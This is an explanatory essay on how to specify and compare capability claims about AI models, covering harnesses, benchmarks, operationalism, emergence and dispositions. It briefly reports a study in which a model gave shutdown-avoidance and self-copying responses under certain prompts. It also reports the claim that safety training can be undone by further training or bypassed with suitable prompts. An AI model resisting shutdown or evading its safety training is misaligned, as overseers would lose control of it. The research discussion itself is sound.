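# Capability Claims About AI Models and How to Individuate Them

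## What a capability claim says

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do something. Examples are "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam" and "this model can write convincing phishing emails". People make such claims mainly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, and the models produce text one small piece at a time. Governments have called for independent testing of what these models can do, and the large developers have publicly agreed to support research into such tests.

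Individuating a capability claim means specifying which capability it is about, so that we can tell when two claims are about the same one. This matters most when people disagree. Suppose one tester reports that a model can add, another reports that it cannot, and both ran honest tests. They may disagree about a fact, but they may just as well have tested different activities that they both call "adding", or different systems that share a name.

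The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), write capability claims in the form "M is able to φ", where M is a particular model and φ is an activity. They mean "able" in the general sense that a batter is able to hit a home run, not that the batter is able to hit one on the next pitch. The form does not imply that M is an agent with intentions, since people also say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture. Harding and Sharadin distinguish these claims from claims about users, which have the form "U is able to φ using M". For example, an inexperienced programmer might be able to create malware with the help of a model that could not create malware alone.

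### From the sentence to a test

To test the claim "M is able to add two-digit numbers", which is close to Harding and Sharadin's own example, a tester first has to say what φ is. If φ is adding positive two-digit integers, there are 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99. Each pair is a query, an occasion for M to show the ability. Including negative numbers would change φ, because 23 + (−34) requires subtraction.

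The choice of queries can narrow the claim without changing its wording. Of the 8,100 pairs, 3,645 require carrying a one out of the units column, as in 27 + 38 but not 23 + 34. A model that got all of those sums wrong and all the others right would score 55% on the full set. It would score 100% if a tester happened to pick only pairs without this carry, but the tester would then have evidence for a narrower claim than the one in the headline.

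The next part of the claim is the success condition, the rule that determines which outputs count as having done φ. For (23, 34), the obvious rule is that the output must match 57. But a program that compares strings will reject "fifty-seven" and "The answer is 57" unless its author allowed for them. Harding and Sharadin describe a real case like this: GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates because it had begun to format its code differently and the scoring rule didn't allow for the change. A tester could also loosen the rule to accept any answer within five of the true sum, which would turn the claim into one about estimating. Or the rule could require the model to represent both numbers internally while it works, in which case a correct output would no longer be enough.

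The tester needs a prompting strategy, a procedure that turns the query (x, y) into an input the model can process, such as "What is x + y?". The tester also has to settle other background conditions, such as whether M may work through the sum in writing before it answers and whether it has a calculator. With a calculator, M only needs to copy two numbers into the tool and copy the result back. That may be all a user cares about, but it is a different capability from adding the numbers without a calculator.

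The last part is how reliable the model must be. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each piece of its output at random from its vocabulary. If that vocabulary has 50,000 entries and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM will start its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" correctly about once in 50,000 tries. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that it can add. How much reliability to require depends on the activity. A bookkeeper might want 999 out of 1,000 sums to be right, whereas Harding and Sharadin point out that a model producing hate speech in a single situation may be cause for concern.

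Spelled out, the claim might be that M, given the prompt "What is x + y?" and no calculator, outputs the exact sum for at least 99% of all pairs of positive two-digit integers. Changing any part of this produces a different claim, which can be false even if the original is true.

### Scores, performance and competence

A benchmark combines several of these choices in a form that others can reuse. It consists of a set of queries and a metric, a formula that turns the results into a number. An addition benchmark might hold 500 pairs and use the share of correct answers as its metric, so that a model with 480 right scores 96%. Researchers who use the same benchmark can compare models knowing that they mean the same thing by "adding". In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) advise distinguishing the metric from the criterion it quantifies.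 Here the criterion is correctness and the metric is the percentage, and distinguishing them lets researchers ask whether the percentage captures correctness well. Whether the 500 pairs fairly represent the ability to add is a separate question, one of what psychologists call construct validity.

A score records performance, which is what a system did on a particular occasion. Competence is the lasting ability that may or may not show in that performance. Harding and Sharadin take this distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky and illustrate it with Kevin, a man who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin will make mistakes if he is distracted or the room is badly lit, but he still has his expertise, and it would be wrong to conclude from those mistakes that he never had it.

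Language models' performance also depends on the conditions. Their scores often rise when the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, although neither change touches the model's parameters. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing, at least until testers have tried other conditions. The drawback of this view is that a defender of the model can always suggest that the right conditions haven't been found yet. This is a small problem in Kevin's case because everybody knows what good light is.

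Everybody also knows where Kevin ends and the room begins. For a language model that boundary is much less clear.

### Whose capability it is

At the core of a language model is a mathematical function, which Harding and Sharadin write as p with the subscript θ. The θ stands for the parameters, or weights, the numbers that training has settled. The function takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. That is all it does. It takes in no text and puts out none, so someone has to add a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and an inference procedure, which turns the scores into a choice of the next token. The usual procedure converts the score z of each token i into a probability:

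P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that after "23 + 34 =" only the tokens "57" and "58" have any real chance, and that the score of "57" is higher by 2. The model then outputs "57" about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 73% of the time at a temperature of 2, and 100% of the time if it always takes the top-scoring token. If the claim requires 80% reliability on this addition problem, the same weights can pass or fail depending on a setting that isn't part of the weights.

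M could be the weights and the architecture that determines how they are combined, or it could be the weights plus a harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs, tools and memory during a test. It could also be the product people use, with its hidden instructions, filters and connections to other programs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews several dozen official and technical documents and finds that many of them blur the line between "model" and "system". It proposes calling the trained parameters and architecture the model, and the model plus an interface and other components the system.

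Courts and regulators have had to make this distinction in practice. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese dispute over AlienChat, an application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held the developers at fault, not the underlying model, reasoning that components they had added led the model to produce the material.

Whether a capability claim is true can depend on whether it is about the model or the system that contains it. If a homework site runs M behind a filter that blocks every output containing a number, in figures or in words, pupils will never get the answer to a sum. "It can add" is then true of M's weights but false of the site. Harding and Sharadin discuss the same set-up with harmful outputs and a filter that never fails, and conclude that the model keeps its general ability while the combination of model and filter lacks it.

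For their purposes, Harding and Sharadin count the weights and architecture as the model, and treat the tokenizer, temperature, prompts and filters as background conditions. Carro and colleagues draw a similar line between "identity conditions" (architecture, parameters, version, whether someone has fine-tuned the model) and "operational context" (temperature, plugins, limits on computation), though for them a capability claim is usually about an AI system. Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary is largely a matter of convention, but they offer a rule for choosing a sensible one. Under their "fixed point" perspective, it makes sense to count a feature of the surrounding software as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations of that model. Tokenizers stay outside because some researchers vary them, and have improved scores by doing so. An elaborate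 arrangement that chains many calls to a model, however, may deserve to count as a new model.

### One model, two scores

Two recent results illustrate the rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence, describes a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether the player completes the games and how few actions it needs compared with people.

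*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reports two headline scores for OpenAI's newest flagship model: 62.7% and 99.9%. Both used games from the same semi-private set, but the harness differed. ARC Prize's Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

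The headline figures also come from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results separate the effects of these two differences.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
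| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting changes the score by about 45 points on the Standard harness and about three on the Provider Adapter. Astra scores far higher with the adapter at the lowest effort setting than without it at the highest.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already given the likely reason, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation fits ARC Prize's own later measurements.

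Addition is a simpler example. Suppose a harness has M add 27 and 38 one column at a time and erases its working after each column. M adds 7 and 8, writes 5, and loses the carried 1, so it then adds 2 and 3 and gets 55. People who consider keeping track of the carry part of adding will say that M failed, while those who consider the working scratch paper will say that the tester took it away.

ARC Prize chose a plain interface because, as The Decoder reported when the benchmark came out, it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model and not that of the people who build software around it for a particular task. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection, since OpenAI uses the same sort of memory management in its ordinary products. Still, ARC Prize holds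 that a future general intelligence should need only the Standard harness, where the model decides what to write down. On that view, managing one's own notes is part of φ, so the dispute is partly about what M was supposed to do, and not only about where M ends.

Under the fixed point rule, the harness counted as part of the model only while nobody varied it. Anyone who used only the official leaderboard could have counted it that way. Now that ARC Prize runs Astra both ways, the harness is a background condition, and the two scores describe one model under two sets of conditions. Its status changed without any change to Astra's weights. The rule depends on which evaluations are included in "all evaluations", so a person who only tests the finished product, where the memory settings are fixed, can properly count those settings as part of what they are testing.

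ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately and labels the harness each time. Without the label, readers can mistake a difference between harnesses for a difference between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), the comparison that spread after the launch, which TNW had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against a Standard harness score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large gain but smaller than the one reported.

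### The question and four answers

Labels of this kind specify which system a claim is about and how the testers ran it, but not what a capability is or when two claims ascribe the same one. There are four main answers. A capability may be just what a test measures, so that "can add" refers only to a result on a stated set of sums. It may be what a system would do under varied conditions, including untested ones. It may be a theoretical construct, such as numerical reasoning, that researchers infer from scores rather than observe directly. Or it may be fitness for a purpose in a context, in which case adding well enough for a shop's accounts and adding well enough to teach a child could be different capabilities.

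## Capability as what a test measures

The idea that a capability is just what a test measures is a form of operationalism, which holds that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. Operationalism is about a century old and comes from physics and psychology.

### Rods, light and intelligence tests

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. The existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ones and ask what their readings meant. Einstein's special theory of relativity raised a similar problem for him. Physicists had long spoken of distant events as happening at the same time without saying how anyone would check. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that scientists should define their concepts by what they do when they apply them: "we mean by any concept nothing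 more than a set of operations".

Bridgman's main example is length. A person measures a house lot by laying a rod end to end along it and counting how many times it fits. For large pieces of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights a distant point from both ends of the line, and calculates the distance from the angles. The surveyor has to assume that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for it. Bridgman therefore considers length by rods and length by light to be two concepts, which strictly should have two names. Scientists may keep a single name if both methods give the same result wherever both can be used, but only for convenience, because a more accurate measurement might one day show a difference. Where no method of measurement exists, Bridgman holds that the concept has no meaning yet.

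If a capability is whatever a test measures, and M has passed a test on two-digit sums, then "M can add" is a claim only about sums like those. Extending the claim to twenty-digit sums would require a new test, which would define a different concept of being able to add.

The psychologist Edwin Boring made a similar claim about intelligence in 1923, when he wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Army psychologists had recently put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen, which alarmed the public. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, had objected that an intelligence test is not a measure like a foot rule, because people have learned to isolate length and weight but not intelligence. Boring responded to the alarm with a narrower claim, that a score shows how well a person does on tests of this sort and doesn't describe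 their whole mind. Some army surgeons had low scores but were competent at their work.

But Boring offered the narrow definition only as a starting point that later observation might extend. He also described intelligence as a "common factor" that many tests share and that no test measures by itself. If intelligence were just whatever a given test tests, every test would perfectly measure its own kind of intelligence, and nobody would need to look for a common factor.

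### A thesis about meaning and a habit of testers

"Operationalism" can mean a theory of meaning or a working habit. According to the strict theory, "M can add" means the same as "M got 96% of these 500 sums right". The habit is to state the procedure so that others know what the tester did. A tester with this habit needn't hold any theory of meaning. They have chosen an operationalisation, which is a set of tasks and success conditions that stands in for the capability.

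The tester with the habit can say that the 500 sums are a good test of adding, or admit that too few of them involve carrying. For the strict operationalist, it hardly makes sense to ask whether the test is good, because there is no adding apart from the test for it to measure well or badly.

Few people have defended the strict theory for long. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in *Cumulative Record* that Bridgman's statement "cannot be taken literally". Bridgman himself admitted in 1938 that the statement went too far when taken out of context, in a passage Hasok Chang quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). By 1953 Bridgman was complaining that he had created a Frankenstein.

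### Why the view appeals to people who test AI

Alan Turing set an early precedent for AI in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he asked whether a machine could pass for a human in a typed conversation. He proposed this test to replace the unclear question of whether machines can think, not to define thought.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, takes a similar approach to current models, defining capability as what an AI system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This is partly because nobody agrees on what intelligence is, and terms such as "deception" imply intentions that no one has observed. Incompatible accounts of what happens inside a model can also fit the same outputs. Hoscilowicz therefore treats these terms as labels for groups of outputs under a scoring rule.

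The experiment uses 76 scenarios that invite a model to do things like avoid being shut down or copy itself, and a second model labels the responses. When the prompt ended with a short instruction to protect the task from interruption, one version of the Qwen3 model gave responses with the relevant label 81.69% of the time. When the prompt ended with an instruction to be transparent and accept being overridden, the figure was 2.82%. Someone could cite the first number to say that the model "wants to survive", or the second to say that it doesn't. Hoscilowicz reports both numbers along with the instructions, and makes no claim about what the model wants.

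The basis for such claims is also public. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the methodology and includes the full prompt. The model may reason and run Python code. It must submit its answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the attempt ends at 1,000,000. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. A critic who thinks the score understates a model can point to the token limit, for example, and a supporter can reply by citing the same methodology.

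Even when a test's protocol is stated, only people with access to its materials can repeat it. Epoch AI has published only twelve of the benchmark's 338 problems, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset.

Bridgman would not have put the case this way. The AI tester's version of operationalism owes more to the psychologists and philosophers who took up his idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they liked operations for being public, while he insisted that he could rely only on operations he had carried out himself.

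These advantages don't depend on the theory of meaning. Hoscilowicz warns that the measured rates might shift with "non-conceptual prompt wording" and declines to read much into differences of a few points. This is sensible, but a strict operationalist couldn't give this warning, because if the protocol defines the concept, every change of wording changes the concept at least slightly.

### Whether two tests can disagree

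Suppose a model scores 90% on one mathematics benchmark and 40% on another. Most people would ask which score better reflects how good the model is at mathematics. A strict operationalist must say that the scores don't conflict, because they measure two different capabilities, and the model has a lot of one and less of the other. A third benchmark would measure a third capability, and so would an existing benchmark with a new token limit.

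The philosopher Carl Hempel raised this objection about physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts of length and temperature without end. Scientists seek a simple and connected account of what we observe, and they often have to revise how they measure a concept to get one. They can't do that if each way of measuring defines a separate concept.

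A decent reply to Hempel is that he assumed length is one thing with several measures, whereas Bridgman wanted people to show it. We can fairly demand the same of benchmarks. Two tests don't measure the same capability just because both have "mathematics" in the title. A tester could run the same models on both and compare the results on the kinds of problem that both contain. If M solves the algebra problems on one and fails similar ones on the other, the difference may lie in something incidental, such as the required answer format.

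Treating agreement between two tests as evidence that they measure one capability is good advice, but it is inconsistent with the strict thesis, because that capability cannot then be identical with either test. A stricter operationalist can follow Bridgman and say that agreement only justifies using the same name for what the two tests measure. But then there is no reason to expect the tests to agree about the next model, which is usually the one people want to know about.

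### Whether a test can be wrong

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Gillies argued that if the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it works.

FrontierMath is an awkward case for the view that a capability is what a test measures. Epoch AI at first had mathematicians review every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

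Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The old benchmark therefore seems to have been a better guide to the models' ranking than to how many such problems each could solve.

Defining a capability as what a test measures is awkward when the test contains errors. If the answer key of an addition test gives 55 for 27 + 38, a model that outputs 65 loses a mark. If adding is just matching the key, the model got that sum wrong and became better at adding when someone corrected the key. A strict operationalist would likewise have to describe Epoch's correction as a switch from one capability to another, whereas Epoch described it as fixing errors.

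The operationalist can answer that the errors lay in carrying out the procedure. Bridgman's account of measuring with a rod includes a correction for temperature, because a rod that expands in the heat gives a false reading. He also counted calculations on paper as operations. On this reply, the procedure behind FrontierMath was always to compare the model's answer with the mathematically correct one, and using a faulty answer key is an error in carrying it out, like failing to correct for the rod's temperature.

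I think that's right about faulty keys, but it has a price.

It uses correct mathematics, a standard outside the published test, to decide what the test should have been. It also covers only mistakes in the answer key. Epoch AI's reviewers check that a model can't generally reach the answer by shortcuts or pattern matching, without genuine understanding, and a problem can fail this check even if its answer key is correct. The check makes sense only if the capability is something other than the score. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed this idea in 1955 and called it construct validity.

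### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A score also depends on the metric, and one dispute about language models was largely about the choice of metric. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score jumped at that size. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at about 68 billion. If abilities arrive like this, it is hard to predict from tests on small models what larger ones will be able to do.

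In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. Suppose that the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so p approaches 1 as N grows. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right or wrong independently, the probability of getting the whole answer right is about p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the results resemble the published curves.

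For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the two metrics come out as follows.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each step removes one wrong digit on average, but the share of fully correct answers rises by about 3 percentage points, then 14, then 42. On a test with only a few dozen sums, the weakest model would probably score zero and seem unable to add.

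Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on real outputs from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers in the same outputs, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. With a larger set of sums, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that annotators had marked as emergent appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

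Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide gradual gains, and had found that small models were improving on a continuous measure while their scores stayed flat. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. When they used a metric that gives credit for the probability a model assigns to the right option, LaMDA's jumps disappeared as well.

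An operationalist treats giving the exact sum and getting most of its digits right as different capabilities. The first can appear abruptly while the second grows steadily, and these claims are consistent as long as each specifies its metric. Much of the confusion came from leaving the metric out.

Operationalism can't help anyone choose between metrics. Suppose the correct answer to a sum is 5,000. A model that outputs 4,999 is off by 1 but has all four digits wrong, while a model that outputs 9,000 is off by 4,000 but has only one digit wrong, so counting correct digits favours the worse estimate. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, similarly objects that the replacement metric rewards resemblance in form over correctness. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes more generally that the question is partly about how a metric relates to mastering the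 task. To settle that question for addition, a researcher needs some idea of what adding is before choosing how to score it.

The word "emergent" has the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps across BIG-Bench using a formula that divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the size of a typical step between models. The survey points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, although the last step is plainly a jump. This objection assumes that the formula is a test for emergence that can give the wrong answer.

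Later researchers have mostly asked whether anything besides the score changes abruptly. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared them by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four of twelve datasets, two of school and professional examinations and two of mathematical word problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the examinations, the threshold remained when they switched to continuous metrics. One of those metrics did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't always mean progress on the task.

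Two further results show that some jumps in performance survive a change of metric, although a jump in exact-match scores is poor evidence of a jump in the model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add, differing only in their random starting points, fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure of error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing metrics but finds that several continuous measures shift abruptly together during training. These findings cover particular tasks and mostly modest models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

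### Operational definitions without the theory of meaning

Later defenders have kept the procedures but dropped the claim that they exhaust a concept's meaning. The philosopher Uljana Feest, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, finds this attitude among the psychologists themselves. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, measured hunger by the time since a rat's last feeding. He didn't deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment. On Feest's reading, scientists use such a definition to specify, partially and provisionally, what they will treat as a sign of hunger. If illness makes a rat refuse food after a day without eating, the scientist can conclude that the definition has failed in this case and look for a better one.

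Chang's own defence concerns what to do when an existing measure no longer works. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to know the temperature of his kilns, which were hot enough to vaporise the mercury and melt the glass of a thermometer. He made a new scale based on how much pieces of clay shrank. By Bridgman's rule he had a new concept and could have stopped there, but people wanted to know what his numbers meant in degrees Fahrenheit. Wedgwood worked out a conversion, which put his air furnace at 21,877°F.

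The chemist John Daniell didn't believe such figures. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, so its melting point could hardly be four and a half times as high as a red heat visible in daylight. People could make this argument without a thermometer if they were familiar with fire, fuel and metal. For Chang, such practical operations extend the meaning of "temperature" from one range into the next and let people judge whether a new way of measuring it is any good.

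Testers face the same problem as Wedgwood when models get nearly everything on a benchmark right and someone writes a harder one. They can use what people already know about the skill to link the new test to the old one. For example, adding twenty-digit numbers uses the same carrying rule as adding two-digit numbers, so if a model did well on the long sums and badly on the short ones, testers would have reason to doubt one of the tests.

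Feest and Chang thus concede that a concept means more than any one way of measuring it, and that a measurement can misrepresent its object. Even so, a stated protocol specifies which result a tester is reporting and what would count as repeating it. It doesn't determine whether FrontierMath measured the same capability before and after June 2026. The two tests differed, so Epoch must have had some reason other than sameness of test for keeping the name.

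## Capability as what a system would do under varied conditions

Epoch could say that both versions of FrontierMath give evidence about the same thing: how often a model would solve hard mathematics problems of this kind, including problems nobody has written yet. A property defined by what something would do under given conditions is called a disposition. If capabilities are dispositions, a test only samples them, so a tester can be wrong about a capability even when the test contains no errors.

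### Fragility

Fragility is the standard example of a disposition. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even while it's intact, because it would probably break if someone hit it hard enough. People can see that an apple is red by looking at it, but to find out whether a glass is fragile, they have to consider what would happen in circumstances that may never arise.

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities have the same structure as dispositions such as fragility. They adopt earlier philosophers' view that a disposition has a causal basis, comes in degrees and allows comparisons. A glass's material and the force of a blow together cause it to break, just as a model's parameters and the problem together cause its answer. Some glasses are more fragile than others, and people can compare the fragility of two glasses even if nobody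 has hit them equally hard.

A disposition can be present without showing. A glass in a protective box is still fragile, although someone who drops the box and finds the glass whole might think otherwise. Voudouris and colleagues warn testers not to measure the glass and the box together when they mean to measure only the glass. The homework site's filter likewise kept a disposition from showing.

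To test how fragile a glass is, we know to vary the force applied to it. With a language model, the condition that matters could be the wording of the prompt, the length of the numbers in a problem, the available tools or something nobody has thought of. Harding and Sharadin look for the conditions in which a model does best. Voudouris and colleagues make the task harder in measured steps and record how the results change.

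### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional, in which being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Harding and Sharadin trace this approach back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. It fits Kevin well, since he would get the vases right if he tried in good light, but a language model less easily, because it isn't clear that a model tries to do anything.

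Harding and Sharadin start from a simpler view, which they think most people in machine learning hold. On this view, a model M is able to φ if there are some background conditions in which M reliably φs. Failure on one prompt therefore doesn't show that M is unable to φ, because another prompt may work. But this view attributes abilities too readily. Suppose a tester writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", then does the same for 27 + 38 with 65 in the instruction, and so on through all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. A model that can only copy numbers will get every sum right, so on the simple view it is able to add.

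Their own conditional analysis adds a clause to exclude such cases. M is able to φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across queries: if M's output is best explained as directed at φ-ing, then M succeeds at φ-ing.

Harding and Sharadin call the "if" part "trying", in a sense that requires no intention. M is trying to add when adding explains its output better than copying, multiplying or guessing does.

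### The perturbation test

A good explanation also predicts what would have happened if things had been different. Harding and Sharadin use this to turn "best explained as directed at φ-ing" into a test of a model's behaviour. An output passes if it meets two conditions:

- M gives a different output when the tester changes the input in a way that is relevant to φ.
- M gives the same output when the tester changes the input in a way that is irrelevant to φ.

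In the case of addition, changing the numbers is relevant and changing only the wording is irrelevant. The table applies the test to three prompts from Harding and Sharadin's paper, all of which have produced the output 57.

| Prompt | 24 replaces 23 | "plus" replaces "+" | Attempt to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | Output becomes 58 | Output stays 57 | Yes |
| The same, after "Whatever I ask, output 57" | Output stays 57 | Output stays 57 | No |
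| The same, after a request for a random number between 50 and 60 | Output probably changes | Output probably changes | No |

The tester can also check the rival explanation. If M is copying in the second case, changing the 57 in the instruction to 61 should change the output to 61, and changing "output" to "say" should make no difference. Ruling out the random case takes more than one rewording. There are eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, so the same one will come up again about once in eleven tries, and a tester who rewords the question only once will sometimes mistake luck for adding.

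The test does not require the output to be right. If M outputs 58 for 23 + 34, 59 for 24 + 34, and 58 again when the tester rewords the first question, M counts as trying to add and failing.

### The protocol and a worked count

Harding and Sharadin build the analysis into a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose an operationalisation of φ and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
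3. Run every query through M and record the output.
4. Apply a test of trying, which the tester has fixed in advance, and throw away every output that fails it.
5. Conclude that M is able to φ if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain. Otherwise conclude that it is not able to φ.

Suppose a tester gives M 100 sums, once as plain questions and once with the answers in the prompts. M scores 100% when the prompts contain the answers, but it only copies them, so step 4 removes those outputs and the score is no evidence that M can do the sums.

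With the plain question, 60 of the 100 outputs pass the test of trying, and 57 of those 60 are correct. The other 40 are remarks about the history of arithmetic. An ordinary benchmark would report 57%, while the protocol gives 57 out of 60, or 95%. Both figures are accurate. A user can use the first to predict how often this prompt will produce the correct sum, and a tester can use the second to judge how often M adds correctly when it tries. If the claim requires 90% reliability, M meets that requirement only on the second figure.

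The 95% becomes less informative as the number of attempts falls. If M had attempted only six sums, it could have scored 100%, but a model that gets nine sums in ten right would do equally well about half the time. The attempts may also be a biased sample, for example if M attempts only pairs that need no carrying. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution about any model that tries on only a narrow range of queries, though they set no minimum.

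Separating attempts from successes helps explain why some changes to a prompt raise scores. According to Harding and Sharadin, solved examples in the prompt get the model to attempt the intended task, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. If solved examples raised the number of attempts from 60 to 95, M's ordinary score would rise from 57% to about 90%, but its success rate per attempt would still be 95%.

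Harding and Sharadin explain safety training in the same way. Developers often adjust a finished model using people's ratings of its outputs, and the model then produces hate speech much less often. Harding and Sharadin argue that it has mostly kept the ability and now seldom tries. Their evidence is that this training changes the model little compared with its earlier training, that a small amount of further training easily reverses it, and that suitable prompts get around it.

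The analysis also changes what counts as a fair comparison between models. Giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one may hold another back. Harding and Sharadin would compare models under the conditions that suit each one best. To rule out prompts that give the answer away, they would test whether the model is trying to do the task.

### A curve instead of a score

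The five-step protocol ends in a yes or a no. Engineers want to know more about a glass than whether it is fragile, such as how much force it withstands. Voudouris and colleagues want the same for AI systems, and they write the quantity to be measured as

p(v | π, θ)

Capability here is the probability p of a behaviour v, given a context π and a system with properties θ. For addition, v could be giving the correct sum and π could be the number of digits. The tester keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how p changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if π has several parts.

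Voudouris and colleagues illustrate their distrust of single scores by imagining someone who measures the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat. This person dips eight indicators in the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and notes whether the liquid passes a mark, the chocolate melts or the person flinches. Five of the eight respond, so the temperature is recorded as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to give a higher number, but the number also depends on which indicators happened to be available. Voudouris and colleagues think that a score of 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, has the same defect.

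Two invented systems illustrate the loss of information. Both take a test with the same number of sums at each length from one to eight digits.

| Digits in each number | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 to 8 | 0% | 50% |
| Whole test | 50% | 50% |

A shopkeeper whose sums never go beyond four digits could rely on System A but not on System B. Their scores are also equal only because of the range of sums tested. A would score 100% on sums of one to four digits and 0% on sums of five to eight digits, while B would score 50% on both.

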